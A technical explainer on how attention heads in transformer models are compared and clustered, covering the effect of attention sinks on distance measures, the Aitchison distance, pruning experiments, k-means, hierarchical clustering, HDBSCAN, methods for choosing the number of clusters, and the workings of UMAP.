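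This matters for claims that attention becomes more focused during training. In five Pythia models, a family with published training checkpoints, Papamichalis and Ruane calculated the share of the fall in entropy that a fall in content entropy could not explain. It was 30% in the smallest model, with 70 million parameters, 95% in the model with 1 billion, and 79% in the largest, with 1.4 billion. However, they had predicted before the experiment that a different measure of content spread would stay roughly flat, and in the three smallest models it changed by 57% to 85%.

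For comparing heads, they recommend the Aitchison distance, which comes from the statistics of proportions. It takes the logarithm of each weight, subtracts the row's average logarithm, and calculates the Euclidean distance between the results:

zⱼ(p) = ln pⱼ − average of ln p over the row

d(p, q) = √Σ (zⱼ(p) − zⱼ(q))²

For the three example heads, the transformed rows are (2.08, −0.34, −1.73) for p, (1.18, 0.11, −1.28) for q and (2.08, −1.73, −0.34) for r. The distance from p is 1.10 to q and 1.96 to r.

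Logarithms help because they turn ratios into differences, and removing the sink doesn't change the ratios between the other weights. The squared distance therefore splits exactly into two parts:

d(p, q)² = d_content(p, q)² + (b(p) − b(q))²

The content term is the squared Aitchison distance between the two rows after the sink is removed. The sink term compares the heads' sink balances:

b(p) = √((D − 1)/D) × ln(sink weight / geometric mean of the other weights)

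where D is the number of tokens in the row. For p, the geometric mean of 0.08 and 0.02 is 0.04, so b is 0.816 × ln(0.90/0.04) = 2.54. The balance of r is the same, and that of q is 1.44. The squared distance between p and q is 1.21, all of it from the sink term. The squared distance between p and r is 3.84, all of it from the content term.

Only the content distance is unaffected by the sink. Under the full Aitchison distance, p is closer to q than to r in this example, but it would be closer to r if p and r each put more than about 96% of their attention on the sink.

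The Aitchison distance also suits how transformers calculate attention. A softmax exponentiates scores, so the logarithm of the ratio between two weights is the difference between their scores. Adding the same bias to both heads' scores doesn't change the distance. Doubling all the scores doubles every distance, so the distances keep the same ranking.

The drawback of using logarithms is that a tenfold difference between tiny weights counts as much as one between large weights, even though changing a token's weight from 0.001 to 0.0001 usually makes little difference to the head's output. Papamichalis and Ruane checked for this and found that weights below one in a million accounted for at most 4.6% of the squared content distance in any model. That is only partly reassuring, because a weight of one in ten thousand also contributes very little to the output. The logarithm of zero is also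 undefined, so rows must be compared over tokens that both heads can attend to.

### How often the answer changes in real models

Papamichalis and Ruane tested ten models: GPT-2, five sizes of Pythia, Qwen2.5-1.5B, two Llama 3.2 models and the image model ViT-B/16. They ran 2,000 text sequences through the language models and 2,048 photographs through the image model, and averaged each head's rows into one. They drew 50,000 random sets of three heads from each model and checked which of two heads was closer to the third, first with the sink and then without it.

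Between 17% and 47% of the answers reversed. The lowest figures, 17% to 23%, all came from the image model, which has almost no sink. In the nine language models, the range was 31% to 47%. If the two sets of answers were unrelated, about 50% would differ. Five of the models show how the rate tends to rise with the sink:

| Model | Sink's share of the averaged rows | Reversed, cosine | Reversed, Jensen-Shannon | Reversed, Euclidean |
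|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 0.07 | 22% | 17% | 23% |
| Pythia-70M | 0.43 | 34% | 31% | 31% |
| GPT-2 | 0.78 | 36% | 35% | 38% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.80 | 42% | 40% | 42% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.94 | 46% | 44% | 47% |

The content distance never reversed because, by definition, it ignores the sink in both cases. Any measure would be equally consistent if researchers always removed the sink first.

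The averaging method explains part of the effect but not most of it. It combines the rows with a geometric mean, which exaggerates a sink that many rows share. In Pythia-70M, for example, the sink's share was 0.08 in the individual rows but 0.43 in the averaged ones. With ordinary averages, 18% to 45% of answers still reversed.

Two other features of the design make the result harder to interpret. The count gives near-ties the same weight as clear differences, so it doesn't show how often large differences reverse. In the language models, the rows covered only attention from later tokens to the first 64 tokens of each text. This made the rows comparable but discarded 29% to 52% of the attention, including nearly all the attention that a previous-token head gives to the previous token. The experiment therefore compares only how heads distribute attention over the start of a text.

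### Clustering BERT's heads with and without the sink

A reversed comparison matters more if it changes the clusters. To test whether it does, Papamichalis and Ruane rebuilt the analysis of BERT using 512 passages of exactly 128 tokens. They treated two special tokens, the separator and the marker that opens each text, as sinks. They then grouped the heads with average linkage, a form of hierarchical clustering, and compared the clusters with and without the sinks.

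They measured agreement with the adjusted Rand index, which looks at pairs of heads. Suppose one clustering of six heads is {A, B, C} and {D, E, F}, and another is {A, B} and {C, D, E, F}. Of the 15 possible pairs, both clusterings put 4 together and both keep 6 apart. They therefore agree on 10 of 15 pairs, or 67%. This is the plain Rand index, and it looks high partly because some agreement would happen by chance. The adjusted version corrects for that:

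ARI = (S − E) / (M − E)

S is the number of pairs that both clusterings put in the same cluster. Suppose that, out of N pairs, the first clustering puts a pairs together and the second puts b together. Then E = ab/N is the value of S expected by chance, and M = (a + b)/2 is the largest value S could take if the clusterings matched. Here S is 4, a is 6, b is 7 and N is 15, so E is 2.8, M is 6.5 and the index is (S − E)/(M − E) = 1.2/3.7 = 0.32. Identical clusterings score 1, and unrelated ones score about 0.

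The index comparing the clusters of BERT's heads with and without the sinks was between 0.01 and 0.05, depending on the number of clusters. From the clusters found with the sinks included, you could predict almost nothing about which heads would cluster together without them.

The most prominent group was the 68 of the 144 heads that attend mainly to the separator. With the sinks included, one cluster matched this group closely, with a Jaccard index (the number of heads in both sets divided by the number in either) of 0.87 to 0.92. Without the sinks, the best match had an index of only 0.46 to 0.49.

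That second figure also suggests that most of the heads may have ended up in one large cluster once the sinks were removed, rather than forming different groups. A single cluster containing all 144 heads would score 68/144, or 0.47, and would have an adjusted Rand index of exactly 0 with any other clustering.

The averaging could have contributed to this. Clark and colleagues compared heads token by token and then summed the divergences, while Papamichalis and Ruane averaged each head's rows first. A previous-token head and a next-token head both look diffuse when averaged over all positions in a text, because each position is the target only once. The re-analysis shows that the separator dominates the averaged version of the clustering, but it is weaker evidence about what the original token-by-token distances would give without the separator.

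The choice of distance still affects the results after the sink is removed. On content attention alone, Jensen-Shannon divergence and the Aitchison distance ranked pairs of heads very similarly, with rank correlations of about 0.96 or more. But they gave different nearest neighbours for 13% to 27% of heads, and the adjusted Rand index between their clusterings ranged from 0.33 to 0.87 across the ten models. Researchers also have to decide which tokens count as the sink. Removing the first four tokens instead of only the first changed 1% to 18% of the answers, even for the content distance.

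### Which distance is more useful?

Whether to keep or remove attention to the sink depends on the purpose of the grouping. For example, 68 of BERT's heads attend mainly to the separator, which is worth keeping in the comparison when looking for heads that are often idle. The sink can hide the differences that matter for finding induction heads, so it is probably better to remove it for that search.

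Papamichalis and Ruane also tested which distance is better for finding heads a model can do without. They called a head redundant if its nearest neighbour was very close, removed the 20% most redundant heads, and measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. For comparison, they removed random heads twice.

| Model | No heads removed | Jensen-Shannon, sink kept | Jensen-Shannon, sink removed | Content distance | Random heads |
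|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 43.5 | 74.5 | 106 | 105 | 171, 314 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 20.4 | 33.4 | 593 | 378 | 47, 54 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 14.8 | 112 | 28.1 | 30.3 | 30, 35 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 15.3 | 2,094 | 70.5 | 63.6 | 187, 296 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 12.1 | 311 | 25.3 | 40.2 | 39, 309 |

Keeping the sink worked better in GPT-2 and Pythia-1.4B, and removing it worked better in the other three models. The differences were often large. In Llama-3.2-1B, keeping the sink when choosing heads to remove was at least seven times worse than choosing them at random. The method seems to have selected heads that were particularly important to the model's performance, since a strong sink that only made the distances noisy should have given a result close to random.

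The content distance was unreliable too. In Pythia-1.4B, it did about seven times worse than random removal, and in Qwen2.5-1.5B it did about as well as random removal. The results also depended on the procedure. When the researchers compared heads only within a layer and kept one of each redundant pair, the content distance gave the best results in Qwen and both Llama models but raised GPT-2's perplexity to 449.

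One possible explanation is how much the sink varies between heads. A strong sink that nearly every head shares doesn't help to distinguish them, but one that only some heads have may mark a real difference. This rule fitted all nine language models, but it had been derived from them. Papamichalis and Ruane then applied the rule unchanged to three new models. It was right about one, wrong about another, and made no prediction for the third, which fell between its two thresholds.

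### Comparing what heads compute

Comparing the vectors that heads compute can reveal differences that attention rows miss, but each head has its own coordinates, so the fifth number in one head's query vector has no particular relation to the fifth number in another's. Raw weights have the same problem. *Low-Rank Key Value Attention* (2026) points out that rotating a head's internal coordinates can leave its attention unchanged while making its weight matrices look entirely different. Some methods avoid this by comparing the subspaces that the weights span, as *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* does.

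Outputs are easier to compare after the output matrix has been applied, because every head then writes to the same residual stream. Researchers can take the cosine similarity of two heads' outputs or measure how each output affects the model's answer. *HydraHead* (Tan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect in Qwen3-1.7B on a task that requires finding information in a long text. Within a layer, a few heads contributed substantially to the correct answer and many contributed almost nothing. Heads in the same layer can therefore differ greatly in effect, even though BERT's same-layer heads often had similar attention patterns.

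Huang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Looking Inside LLMs*, compared heads by their internal activity. They used query vectors, which determine what a head looks for, rather than its output. They gave each model 400 reasoning questions and averaged each head's query vector over the tokens of its answer, which produced one vector per head per question. They then used canonical correlation analysis, which finds the directions in two sets of vectors that vary together most closely. This solves the problem of coordinates, because the directions don't have to match in advance. The similarity score is

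S = Σ ½ ln((1 + ρₖ) / (1 − ρₖ))

where ρ₁, ρ₂, … are the correlations along successive pairs of directions. The formula gives extra weight to correlations close to 1.

Huang and colleagues connected the most similar 25% of head pairs to form a network. Among six models, those that did better on the reasoning questions had networks with a stronger "small-world" structure, meaning tight local groups joined by short paths. The same relationship held across successive checkpoints of one Pythia model. Pruning guided by the network also preserved performance better than the alternatives they tested, which suggests the similarities capture something useful.

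But two heads with similar queries can still attend to different tokens if their keys differ, or write different information if their values differ. The score is also a sum, so heads whose queries vary in many directions can score higher than heads whose queries vary in only a few. With 400 questions, canonical correlation analysis can find sizeable correlations between unrelated heads if it compares many directions.

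## Sorting heads into clusters

A clustering algorithm divides the heads into groups, using either the distances between them or the signatures themselves. Studies of attention heads often use k-means, agglomerative clustering or HDBSCAN. Each looks for groups of a particular shape, so they can divide the same heads differently.

### Putting the features on a common scale

A signature often mixes statistics with different units, and the one with the biggest numbers then dominates the Euclidean distance. Take three invented heads, with values chosen for easy arithmetic:

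| Head | Entropy | Sink mass |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| B | 2.0 | 0.9 |
| C | 1.1 | 0.1 |

A and B both give the sink 90% of their attention, while C gives it 10%. But the distance from A is 1.00 to B and √(0.1² + 0.8²) = 0.81 to C, so A's nearest neighbour is C. Entropy can outweigh sink mass in the distance because it can differ by several units between heads, while sink mass can differ by at most 1.

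The usual fix is to divide each feature by its standard deviation across all heads. Suppose the standard deviation is 1.5 for entropy and 0.3 for sink mass. The distance from A is then 1.0/1.5 = 0.67 to B and √(0.07² + 2.67²) = 2.67 to C, so B is A's nearest neighbour. Most researchers also subtract the mean, which doesn't affect distances.

Standardising the features gives each one equal weight, including any that are mostly noise. It also magnifies rare properties. If 3% of heads have an induction score of 0.9 and the rest score 0, the standard deviation is about 0.15, so the two groups are almost six standard deviations apart. If a feature instead has one value for half the heads and another value for the rest, the groups are only two standard deviations apart. Standardising therefore makes it easier for a few induction heads to form their own cluster.

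### K-means

K-means represents each cluster by its centre, the average of its members' signatures. The user chooses the number of clusters, k, and the algorithm looks for the k centres with the smallest sum of squared errors:

SSE = Σ (distance from each head to its nearest centre)²

K-means starts from k centres, often k heads picked at random. It assigns every head to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of the heads assigned to it, and repeats these two steps until no head changes cluster.

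For example, suppose seven heads have sink masses of 0.10, 0.12, 0.14, 0.40, 0.42, 0.44 and 0.90, and k is 2. If the centres start at 0.10 and 0.40, the first three heads are assigned to the first centre and the remaining four to the second. The centres move to 0.12 and 0.54, no head changes cluster, and the algorithm stops with an SSE of 0.174. If the centres start at 0.10 and 0.90, the algorithm puts the first six heads in one cluster and the last head in the other, with an SSE of 0.137.

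Neither step can increase the SSE, and there are only finitely many ways to divide the heads, so k-means always stops. However, Schubert (2022) explains in *Stop using the elbow criterion for k-means* that it may not stop at the best solution. Researchers usually run it from several starting points and keep the result with the lowest SSE. In the example, they would keep the second result, even though it merges two obviously separate groups to accommodate one unusual head.

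K-means always places a flat boundary between two neighbouring clusters, halfway between their centres. It therefore works best on compact, roundish groups of similar width. It tends to cut a long, thin group into pieces, and a wide group can lose its outer members to a narrow one nearby. It also assigns every head to a cluster, including outliers.

K-means returns k clusters whether or not the data contain any. If sink mass varied evenly from 0 to 1, k-means with k = 2 would split the heads at 0.5, and with k = 4 it would split them at 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75. Heads at 0.49 and 0.51 would then be in different clusters, while heads at 0.26 and 0.49 would be in the same one.

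### Agglomerative clustering

Agglomerative clustering starts with every head in its own cluster and repeatedly merges the two closest clusters until only one is left. This produces a tree, which the user cuts at a chosen distance to get clusters.

Once a cluster has more than one member, the algorithm needs a rule, called the linkage, for measuring its distance to other clusters. Suppose the distance between two heads is 1 minus their correlation, and that it is 0.2 between A and B, 0.3 between B and C, and 0.6 between A and C. A and B merge first. Whether C joins them before a cut at 0.5 depends on the linkage:

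| Linkage | Uses the distance between | {A, B} to C | C joins? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single | the closest two members | 0.30 | yes |
| Average | all pairs, averaged | 0.45 | yes |
| Complete | the farthest two members | 0.60 | no |

Average linkage puts A and C in the same cluster although their correlation is only 0.4. *Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?* uses this linkage with a cut at 0.50, and its appendix notes that two heads in the same cluster can still correlate below 0.50. In each of 17 models, the researchers clustered the 20 heads whose outputs best matched human brain recordings. The same cut gave between 3 and 13 clusters per model. With 13 clusters, most must have only one or two heads.

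Single linkage can find groups of any shape, but one stray head between two groups can merge them. Complete and average linkage favour more compact groups. Ward's linkage merges the two clusters whose union adds least to the variance within clusters, which k-means also tries to minimise, so both methods favour round groups. *Metaphor Is Not All Attention Needs* (2026) used Ward's linkage to group the 40 layers of the language model Qwen3-14B, rather than individual heads, by their attention behaviour.

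If heads are evenly spaced along a continuum, single linkage puts them all in one cluster when the cut is above the spacing, and puts each head in its own cluster when the cut is below it. The other linkages split the continuum into segments, and a lower cut gives more segments.

A hierarchical clustering tree shows coarse and fine groupings at once, but it always splits into two groups at the top, so finding two main groups isn't evidence that there are two kinds of head. *Interpreting Attention Heads for Image-to-Text Information Flow in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) clustered heads in LLaVA-1.5-7B, a model that answers questions about images. One cluster contained heads the model used for all samples, and the other contained heads it used only for particular ones. This is a sensible description of the two extremes, but a head could also matter for half the samples, and the split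 alone doesn't show how many such heads there are.

### HDBSCAN

HDBSCAN treats dense regions separated by sparse ones as clusters, and leaves heads in the sparse regions unassigned. The documentation for hdbscan, a Python library that implements it, describes the method as a version of single linkage that is less sensitive to stray points.

The algorithm begins by measuring how crowded each head's surroundings are. A head's core distance is the distance to its m-th nearest neighbour, where the user chooses m. HDBSCAN then replaces the distance between two heads with their mutual reachability distance:

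d_reach(a, b) = max{core(a), core(b), d(a, b)}

This barely changes distances in crowded regions but moves isolated heads further from all the others. For the seven heads in the k-means example, setting m = 2 gives a core distance of at most 0.04 for the first six and 0.48 for the head at 0.90.

Next, we can link every pair of heads whose mutual reachability distance is below a threshold, then gradually lower that threshold. All seven heads stay connected until the threshold reaches 0.48, when the head at 0.90 drops out. At 0.26, the other six split into two groups of three, which stay connected until 0.04.

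The user also sets a minimum cluster size. If a split removes fewer heads than this minimum, HDBSCAN treats them as dropping out of a cluster that otherwise continues. With a minimum of 3, the head at 0.90 drops out of the full set, while the split at 0.26 creates two new clusters.

To decide whether to keep the two small clusters or the large one they came from, HDBSCAN gives each a stability score:

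stability = Σ (λ_p − λ_birth)

Here λ is 1 divided by the threshold, λ_birth is its value when the cluster first appears, and λ_p is its value when head p leaves. Each group of three appears at λ = 1/0.26 ≈ 3.8 and lasts until λ = 1/0.04 = 25, so its stability is 3 × 21.2, or about 63. If the full set starts at λ = 0, its stability is about 25. The two groups have a higher combined stability, so HDBSCAN keeps them, and the head at 0.90 stays unassigned.

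The algorithm can keep clusters at different thresholds, so it can find groups that differ in density as well as shape. If the data form a smooth continuum with no sparse gap, the appropriate result is one cluster. The library doesn't return a single cluster unless the user allows it, so with the default settings a chance bump in density may appear as a cluster.

The minimum cluster size matters because important groups of heads can be very small. In *Induction Meets Biology*, one protein model's cluster of induction heads had only seven members, so a minimum of ten would have ruled it out. Density is also hard to estimate from a few hundred heads when each has twenty or more features.

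One way around this is to reduce the number of dimensions first. Katzy and colleagues call UMAP followed by HDBSCAN the standard pipeline. They had far more data than most studies because they clustered individual attention patterns. For each head in the StarCoder2 models, they used UMAP to reduce about 110,000 patterns to eight dimensions, then clustered that head's patterns separately. A cluster in that study is therefore a kind of pattern that one head produces, and some heads produced many kinds. In this pipeline, HDBSCAN measures density after UMAP has rearranged the points, so it can find clusters that are artefacts of the projection.

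### Choosing the number of clusters

A common way to choose k is to plot the SSE for several values of k and look for an "elbow", the point after which extra clusters reduce the SSE only slightly. The table shows the lowest SSE for each k as a percentage of its value for one cluster. The first column of results is for the seven heads, and the second is for many heads spread evenly along a line, where the SSE is proportional to 1/k².

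| k | Seven heads | Evenly spread heads |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 29% | 25% |
| 3 | 0.3% | 11% |
| 4 | 0.2% | 6% |

The curve for the seven heads has a clear elbow at 3. But the curve for the evenly spread heads also falls steeply and then flattens, and someone could easily see an elbow at 2 or 3. Schubert found that elbow plots looked much the same for three well-separated clusters, uniform data and a single normal distribution. Stretching an axis or including more values of k can also move the apparent elbow. Robert Thorndike, the psychologist usually credited with the method, ended his discussion of it by imagining a reader asking about his units.

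The silhouette compares each head's distance to its own cluster with its distance to the nearest other one:

s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

Here a is the head's average distance to the other members of its cluster, and b is its average distance to the members of the closest other cluster. A score near 1 means the head fits its cluster well, a score near 0 means it lies between two clusters, and a negative score suggests it belongs in another cluster. A head alone in its cluster scores 0. Researchers average the scores over all heads and choose the k with the highest average.

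With k = 3 for the seven heads, the head at 0.40 has a = 0.03 and b = 0.28, so its silhouette is 0.89. The average silhouette is 0.78, compared with 0.58 for the best two-cluster solution, so choosing k by the highest average correctly gives three clusters.

The silhouette needs at least two clusters, so it can't be used to select a single cluster. If k-means splits evenly spread heads in half, the average silhouette is about 0.63, higher than the 0.58 for two clusters of the seven heads. In Schubert's tests, the silhouette was highest at four clusters for uniform data and three for a normal distribution.

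A high score therefore means little until researchers know what structureless data would give. The gap statistic makes this comparison by generating random data sets without clusters and running k-means on them too:

Gap(k) = average ln SSE for the random data − ln SSE for the real data

A large gap means k clusters fit the real data much better than they fit the random data. Schubert found that this method correctly chose one cluster for the normal distribution. It failed on uniform data, where its result also varied with the random seed.

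Attention heads can look clustered next to uniform random data simply because their features are related. A head with most of its attention on one token can't also have very high entropy, but uniform random values for sink mass and entropy would include many such impossible combinations. A stricter comparison is to draw simulated heads from one normal distribution with the same averages and correlations as the real heads, then run the whole procedure on them. If the real heads score 0.40 and the simulated ones usually score 0.38, there is little reason to think the clusters are real.

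*Induction Meets Biology* applies k-means to the heads that two protein models consistently used to recognise repeated sequences, 149 in ESM-3 and 102 in ESM-C. After standardising the features, the researchers tried every k from 2 to 10. Both models had an elbow at 3. The silhouette score was also highest at 3 for ESM-3, but for ESM-C it was highest at 2, with 3 close behind. The researchers chose 3 for both because k = 2 tended to merge heads that attend at a fixed offset with heads that attend to particular amino acids.

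| Cluster | Heads in ESM-3 | Average induction score | Heads in ESM-C | Average induction score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed offset | 99 | 0.03 | 62 | 0.03 |
| Amino-acid bias | 43 | 0.05 | 28 | 0.04 |
| Induction | 7 | 0.65 | 12 | 0.49 |

Choosing the most interpretable number of clusters is reasonable if the aim is to describe the heads, but it makes the result weaker evidence that exactly three kinds exist. The researchers also tested for significance and found that every feature differed between clusters (p < 0.01). This adds very little evidence, because k-means chooses clusters to make their averages differ. Cutting an even continuum in half would also produce two groups with significantly different averages. Schubert warns against this kind of test for the same reason. The induction cluster is more convincing because its average score is more than ten times that of either other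 cluster.

### Four clusters in BERT-large

An early attempt to sort heads with an algorithm came from Guan, Leng and colleagues (2020), in *How Far Does BERT Look At*. They studied the 384 heads of BERT-large, which has 24 layers of 16, and described each head with 21 numbers. Four were the shares of its attention on the opening marker, the separator, commas and full stops. One was its attention to the current token, and the other 16 measured attention at different distances:

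F(i) = (1/L) Σₛ Σₜ A(s, s ± t)

L is the length of the text, s runs over all its tokens, and t runs over the distances in window i, which is L/16 tokens wide. The researchers averaged all 21 features over 1,000 samples from SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages.

These features separate short-range from long-range attention well but are too coarse for finer distinctions. In a text of 320 tokens, each window covers 20 distances in both directions, so a previous-token head, a next-token head and a head that attends 15 tokens back would have almost the same signature.

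To find out whether the heads formed clusters, Guan and colleagues plotted them with t-SNE, a mapping method related to UMAP that can make clusters look more distinct than they are. They saw four groups on the plot, so they ran k-means with k = 4.

| Cluster | Where the heads mostly attend | Share of heads | Main location |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | distant tokens | 26.04% | early layers |
| Diagonal | nearby tokens | 25.56% | almost all layers |
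| Dense and vertical | distant and special tokens | 34.11% | middle layers |
| Vertical | special tokens | 13.28% | later layers |

The printed shares add up to 98.99%. Three of them correspond to whole numbers of heads (100, 131 and 51), which leaves 102 heads, or 26.56%, for the diagonal cluster. The printed 25.56% is probably a misprint.

The largest cluster is described as a mixture of two others. This could mean that BERT has a distinct kind of head that combines both behaviours, or that its heads range gradually from dense to vertical and k-means cut that range into three.

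A Gaussian mixture model, which describes the data as overlapping bell-shaped clouds, gave similar clusters. This is some evidence that the clusters don't depend on k-means, but like k-means, a Gaussian mixture divides a continuum into as many parts as the user requests.

The researchers also measured how stable the clusters were, following a method from von Luxburg's *Clustering stability* (2010). They fitted the clusters to a random half of the data, used the result to assign the whole data set, and repeated this ten times. The share of samples assigned consistently was 95.98% for the pre-trained model, 96.26% for a version fine-tuned on SQuAD, and 95.98% and 94.37% for versions fine-tuned on two other tasks.

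The paper is unclear about whether the random half consisted of heads or texts. It uses the terms "training data" and "input samples", which suggests texts. But k-means clusters heads, each averaged over all the texts, and the paper concludes that over 95% of heads cluster stably. The most natural reading is that each fit used 192 heads and then assigned all 384 to clusters.

A score of 95.98% doesn't correspond to a whole number of heads out of 384 or texts out of 1,000, so it may be an average over pairs of fits.

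If the researchers resampled heads, the test shows that removing half the heads barely moves the cluster boundaries. In that case, each head's features came from the same texts every time, so the test doesn't show whether a head would stay in its cluster if the texts changed.

Fits can also be stable in this way when the heads don't form separate clusters. By a rough calculation, if 384 heads were spread evenly along one feature and k-means split them into two clusters, all ten fits would agree on about 95% of the heads. With four clusters, they would agree on about 75%. The BERT heads scored higher than that, which suggests they are not spread evenly, but the comparison is loose because they have 21 features and their exact score is uncertain. Even unevenly spread heads may not form separate groups.

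von Wegner and Hermann (2026), in *Clustering without clusters*, demonstrated this with four simulated systems, including the butterfly-shaped Lorenz attractor. Each produces a single connected shape with no separate clusters. They ran k-means on 50 simulations of each system, and the centres fell in much the same places every time. The reason is that an uneven shape has some places where cutting it reduces the SSE most, and k-means keeps finding them.

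They also combined seven measures of cluster quality, including the silhouette, into one score, which was best at between four and eight clusters for every system. This was partly a result of the method, since the combined score ignores any option with fewer than four clusters and so could not have shown that there were no clusters. HDBSCAN found a single cluster in each of the four systems.

Guan and colleagues report that three or five clusters were also stable, but that people couldn't tell the resulting patterns apart. So they chose four based on the t-SNE plot and ease of interpretation, and the stability test gave little reason to prefer four over three or five.

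### Where different algorithms agree

Another check is to run several algorithms on the same signatures. Wang, Hoogland and colleagues did this in *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (2024), for a transformer with two layers of eight heads and no feed-forward blocks.

Wang and colleagues built each head's signature from measurements taken during training. They used the local learning coefficient, which estimates how complex a head's learned computation is, based on how much the model's loss rises when the head's weights are changed slightly at random. They calculated it at a series of checkpoints, once on general text and once on computer code, and joined the two curves into one list of numbers for each head.

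They then clustered the heads of each layer separately with four algorithms:

- ordinary k-means with Euclidean distance
- k-means with dynamic time warping, which can match two curves even if one changes earlier or faster
- k-means with a distance that compares the shapes of curves and ignores their height and scale
- agglomerative clustering with Ward's linkage

In the second layer, all four algorithms separated the two induction heads from the other six, which were "multigram" heads that help to predict common sequences of tokens. With more clusters, the multigram heads divided into pairs. Grouping one pair made sense because both heads helped to match brackets. But the algorithms also separated the other two pairs from each other, although the researchers couldn't clearly distinguish them when they examined what the heads did.

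The clustering was less consistent in the first layer. With two clusters, one contained the two previous-token heads, a head that attends to the current token, and a multigram head that had responded to spaces earlier in training. With three clusters, some algorithms separated the current-token head from this group, and others separated the multigram head.

This pattern is expected if the induction heads are far from the rest and the other differences are small. Almost any method will find a wide gap, but the result for narrow gaps depends on how each algorithm measures distance. Agreement between the four still isn't independent confirmation, because they all used the same curves and three were versions of k-means.

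Standardising the curves made little difference here, presumably because they were already in the same units. With only eight heads per layer, the silhouette and two similar scores were poor guides to the number of clusters, so Wang and colleagues chose it by eye. They recommend a majority vote between algorithms, with extra weight for the shape-based version. That version came closest to the groups they had identified visually, but it was worse than the others at separating the multigram heads into finer groups.

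## How UMAP places heads on a map

A signature of nine numbers is a point in nine-dimensional space, so nobody can see directly whether the heads form clumps. UMAP (Uniform Manifold Approximation and Projection) draws the points on a plane. McInnes, Healy and Melville introduced it in *UMAP* (2018) as a general-purpose method and tested it on images, word vectors and gene measurements. Clark and colleagues mapped BERT's heads with multidimensional scaling, which matches all the distances between points as closely as possible, whereas UMAP gives long distances much less weight.

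UMAP first builds a network that links each head to its nearest neighbours and gives every link a weight. It then arranges the heads as dots on a plane so that strongly linked heads are close together and unlinked heads are apart.

### Linking each head to its neighbours

The user chooses a number of neighbours, k, and UMAP finds the k heads nearest to each head. Any measure of dissimilarity can be used, such as the Euclidean distance between signatures or the Jensen-Shannon divergence between attention rows. If attention sinks dominate the distances, they also determine which heads count as neighbours.

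UMAP then converts each distance d into a weight:

w = exp(−(d − ρ) / σ)

Here ρ is the distance to the head's nearest neighbour, so that neighbour always gets a weight of 1. UMAP sets σ separately for each head so that the k weights add up to log₂ k. McInnes and colleagues chose that total by experiment.

Suppose k is 3 and a head's neighbours are at distances 0.5, 0.8 and 1.2. The weights must add up to log₂ 3 = 1.585, which requires a σ of about 0.36:

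| Neighbour | d | d − ρ | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| Second | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.44 |
| Third | 1.2 | 0.7 | 0.15 |

Suppose another head's neighbours are ten times further away, at 5, 8 and 12. For this head, ρ is 5 and σ is about 3.6, and the weights are again 1, 0.44 and 0.15. The isolated head's links are therefore as strong as those of the head with close neighbours.

This rescaling comes from the theory behind UMAP, which assumes that the data are spread evenly over a curved surface (the "manifold" in the name). Real data are denser in some places than others, so UMAP makes the assumption hold approximately by measuring distance in different units around each point, with short units in crowded regions and long ones in sparse regions. HDBSCAN's mutual reachability distance does nearly the opposite. It keeps isolated heads far from everything else, which allows HDBSCAN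 to leave them out of every cluster.

Two heads can give each other different weights, so UMAP combines them:

w = w₁ + w₂ − w₁w₂

If the two weights were independent probabilities that a link exists, the combined weight would be the probability that at least one link does. For example, weights of 0.44 and 0.15 combine to 0.52. The combined weights still partly reflect how isolated a head is. Two heads in a crowd that give each other 0.44 have a combined weight of 0.69, but an isolated head may not be on its neighbour's list at all, in which case the weight stays at 0.44. The isolated head's link to its nearest neighbour has a weight of 1 whether or not that neighbour lists it, so every head has at least one full-strength link.

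### Arranging the dots

In the second stage, UMAP needs a measure of closeness on the plane to compare with the weights. For two dots at distance d it uses

q = 1 / (1 + a d^(2b))

which is 1 when the dots coincide and falls towards 0 as they separate. Islam and Fleischer (2025), in *The Shape of Attraction in UMAP*, give the default values as a = 1.58 and b = 0.89. With these, q is 0.68 at a distance of 0.5, 0.39 at 1, 0.16 at 2 and 0.03 at 5.

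UMAP looks for the arrangement with the lowest cross-entropy, summed over all pairs of heads:

C = Σ [ w ln(w/q) + (1 − w) ln((1 − w)/(1 − q)) ]

Each pair contributes nothing if q equals w, and more as q and w differ. A link with a weight of 0.44 therefore fits best when its dots are 0.89 apart on the map, and one with a weight of 0.15 when its dots are 2.05 apart. These ideal distances are the same whether the heads were originally 0.8 and 1.2 apart or 8 and 12 apart.

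No arrangement on a plane can fit every pair, so the layout depends on how heavily UMAP penalises each error. Placing two heads with a weight of 1 so far apart that q is 0.1 adds a penalty of ln 10, or 2.3. Placing two unlinked heads so close that q is 0.9 adds the same penalty. But the penalty for two unlinked heads is only 0.035 when they are 5 apart and 0.010 when they are 10 apart. Once a gap is reasonably wide, adjusting its width barely reduces the penalty, so readers can learn very little from how wide it is.

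Computing every pair at every step would be slow for large data sets, so UMAP samples them. It goes through the links repeatedly, picking each one with a probability equal to its weight. When it picks a link, it pulls the two dots together, then chooses several other dots at random and pushes the first dot away from each of them. The pull lowers the first term of the cross-entropy, and the push lowers the second. The moves shrink steadily to zero during the run.

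The tightness of the clumps on a UMAP map depends on this shrinking of the moves as well as on the data. Islam and Fleischer show that at full size, the pull overshoots when two dots are less than about 1.07 apart. Two dots 0.5 apart would swap sides and end up 1.74 apart. At a tenth of the size, the same pull would bring them to 0.28 apart. On MNIST, a set of 70,000 images of handwritten digits, the average distance between neighbours on the map was 0.56 when the moves shrank and 1.71 when they stayed at full size.

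### Settings and starting positions

The number of neighbours, called n_neighbors in the software, has the largest effect on what a map can show. A low value preserves fine detail but tends to break the neighbour graph into disconnected pieces, while a higher one captures broader structure but averages away anything smaller than the neighbourhood. The usual default is 15.

The second setting, min_dist, controls how close together dots can be. UMAP chooses a and b so that q stays close to 1 up to a distance of min_dist and falls off exponentially beyond it. McInnes and colleagues consider min_dist essentially aesthetic. A larger value spreads out a clump so that its dots don't overlap, but it doesn't change which heads are linked.

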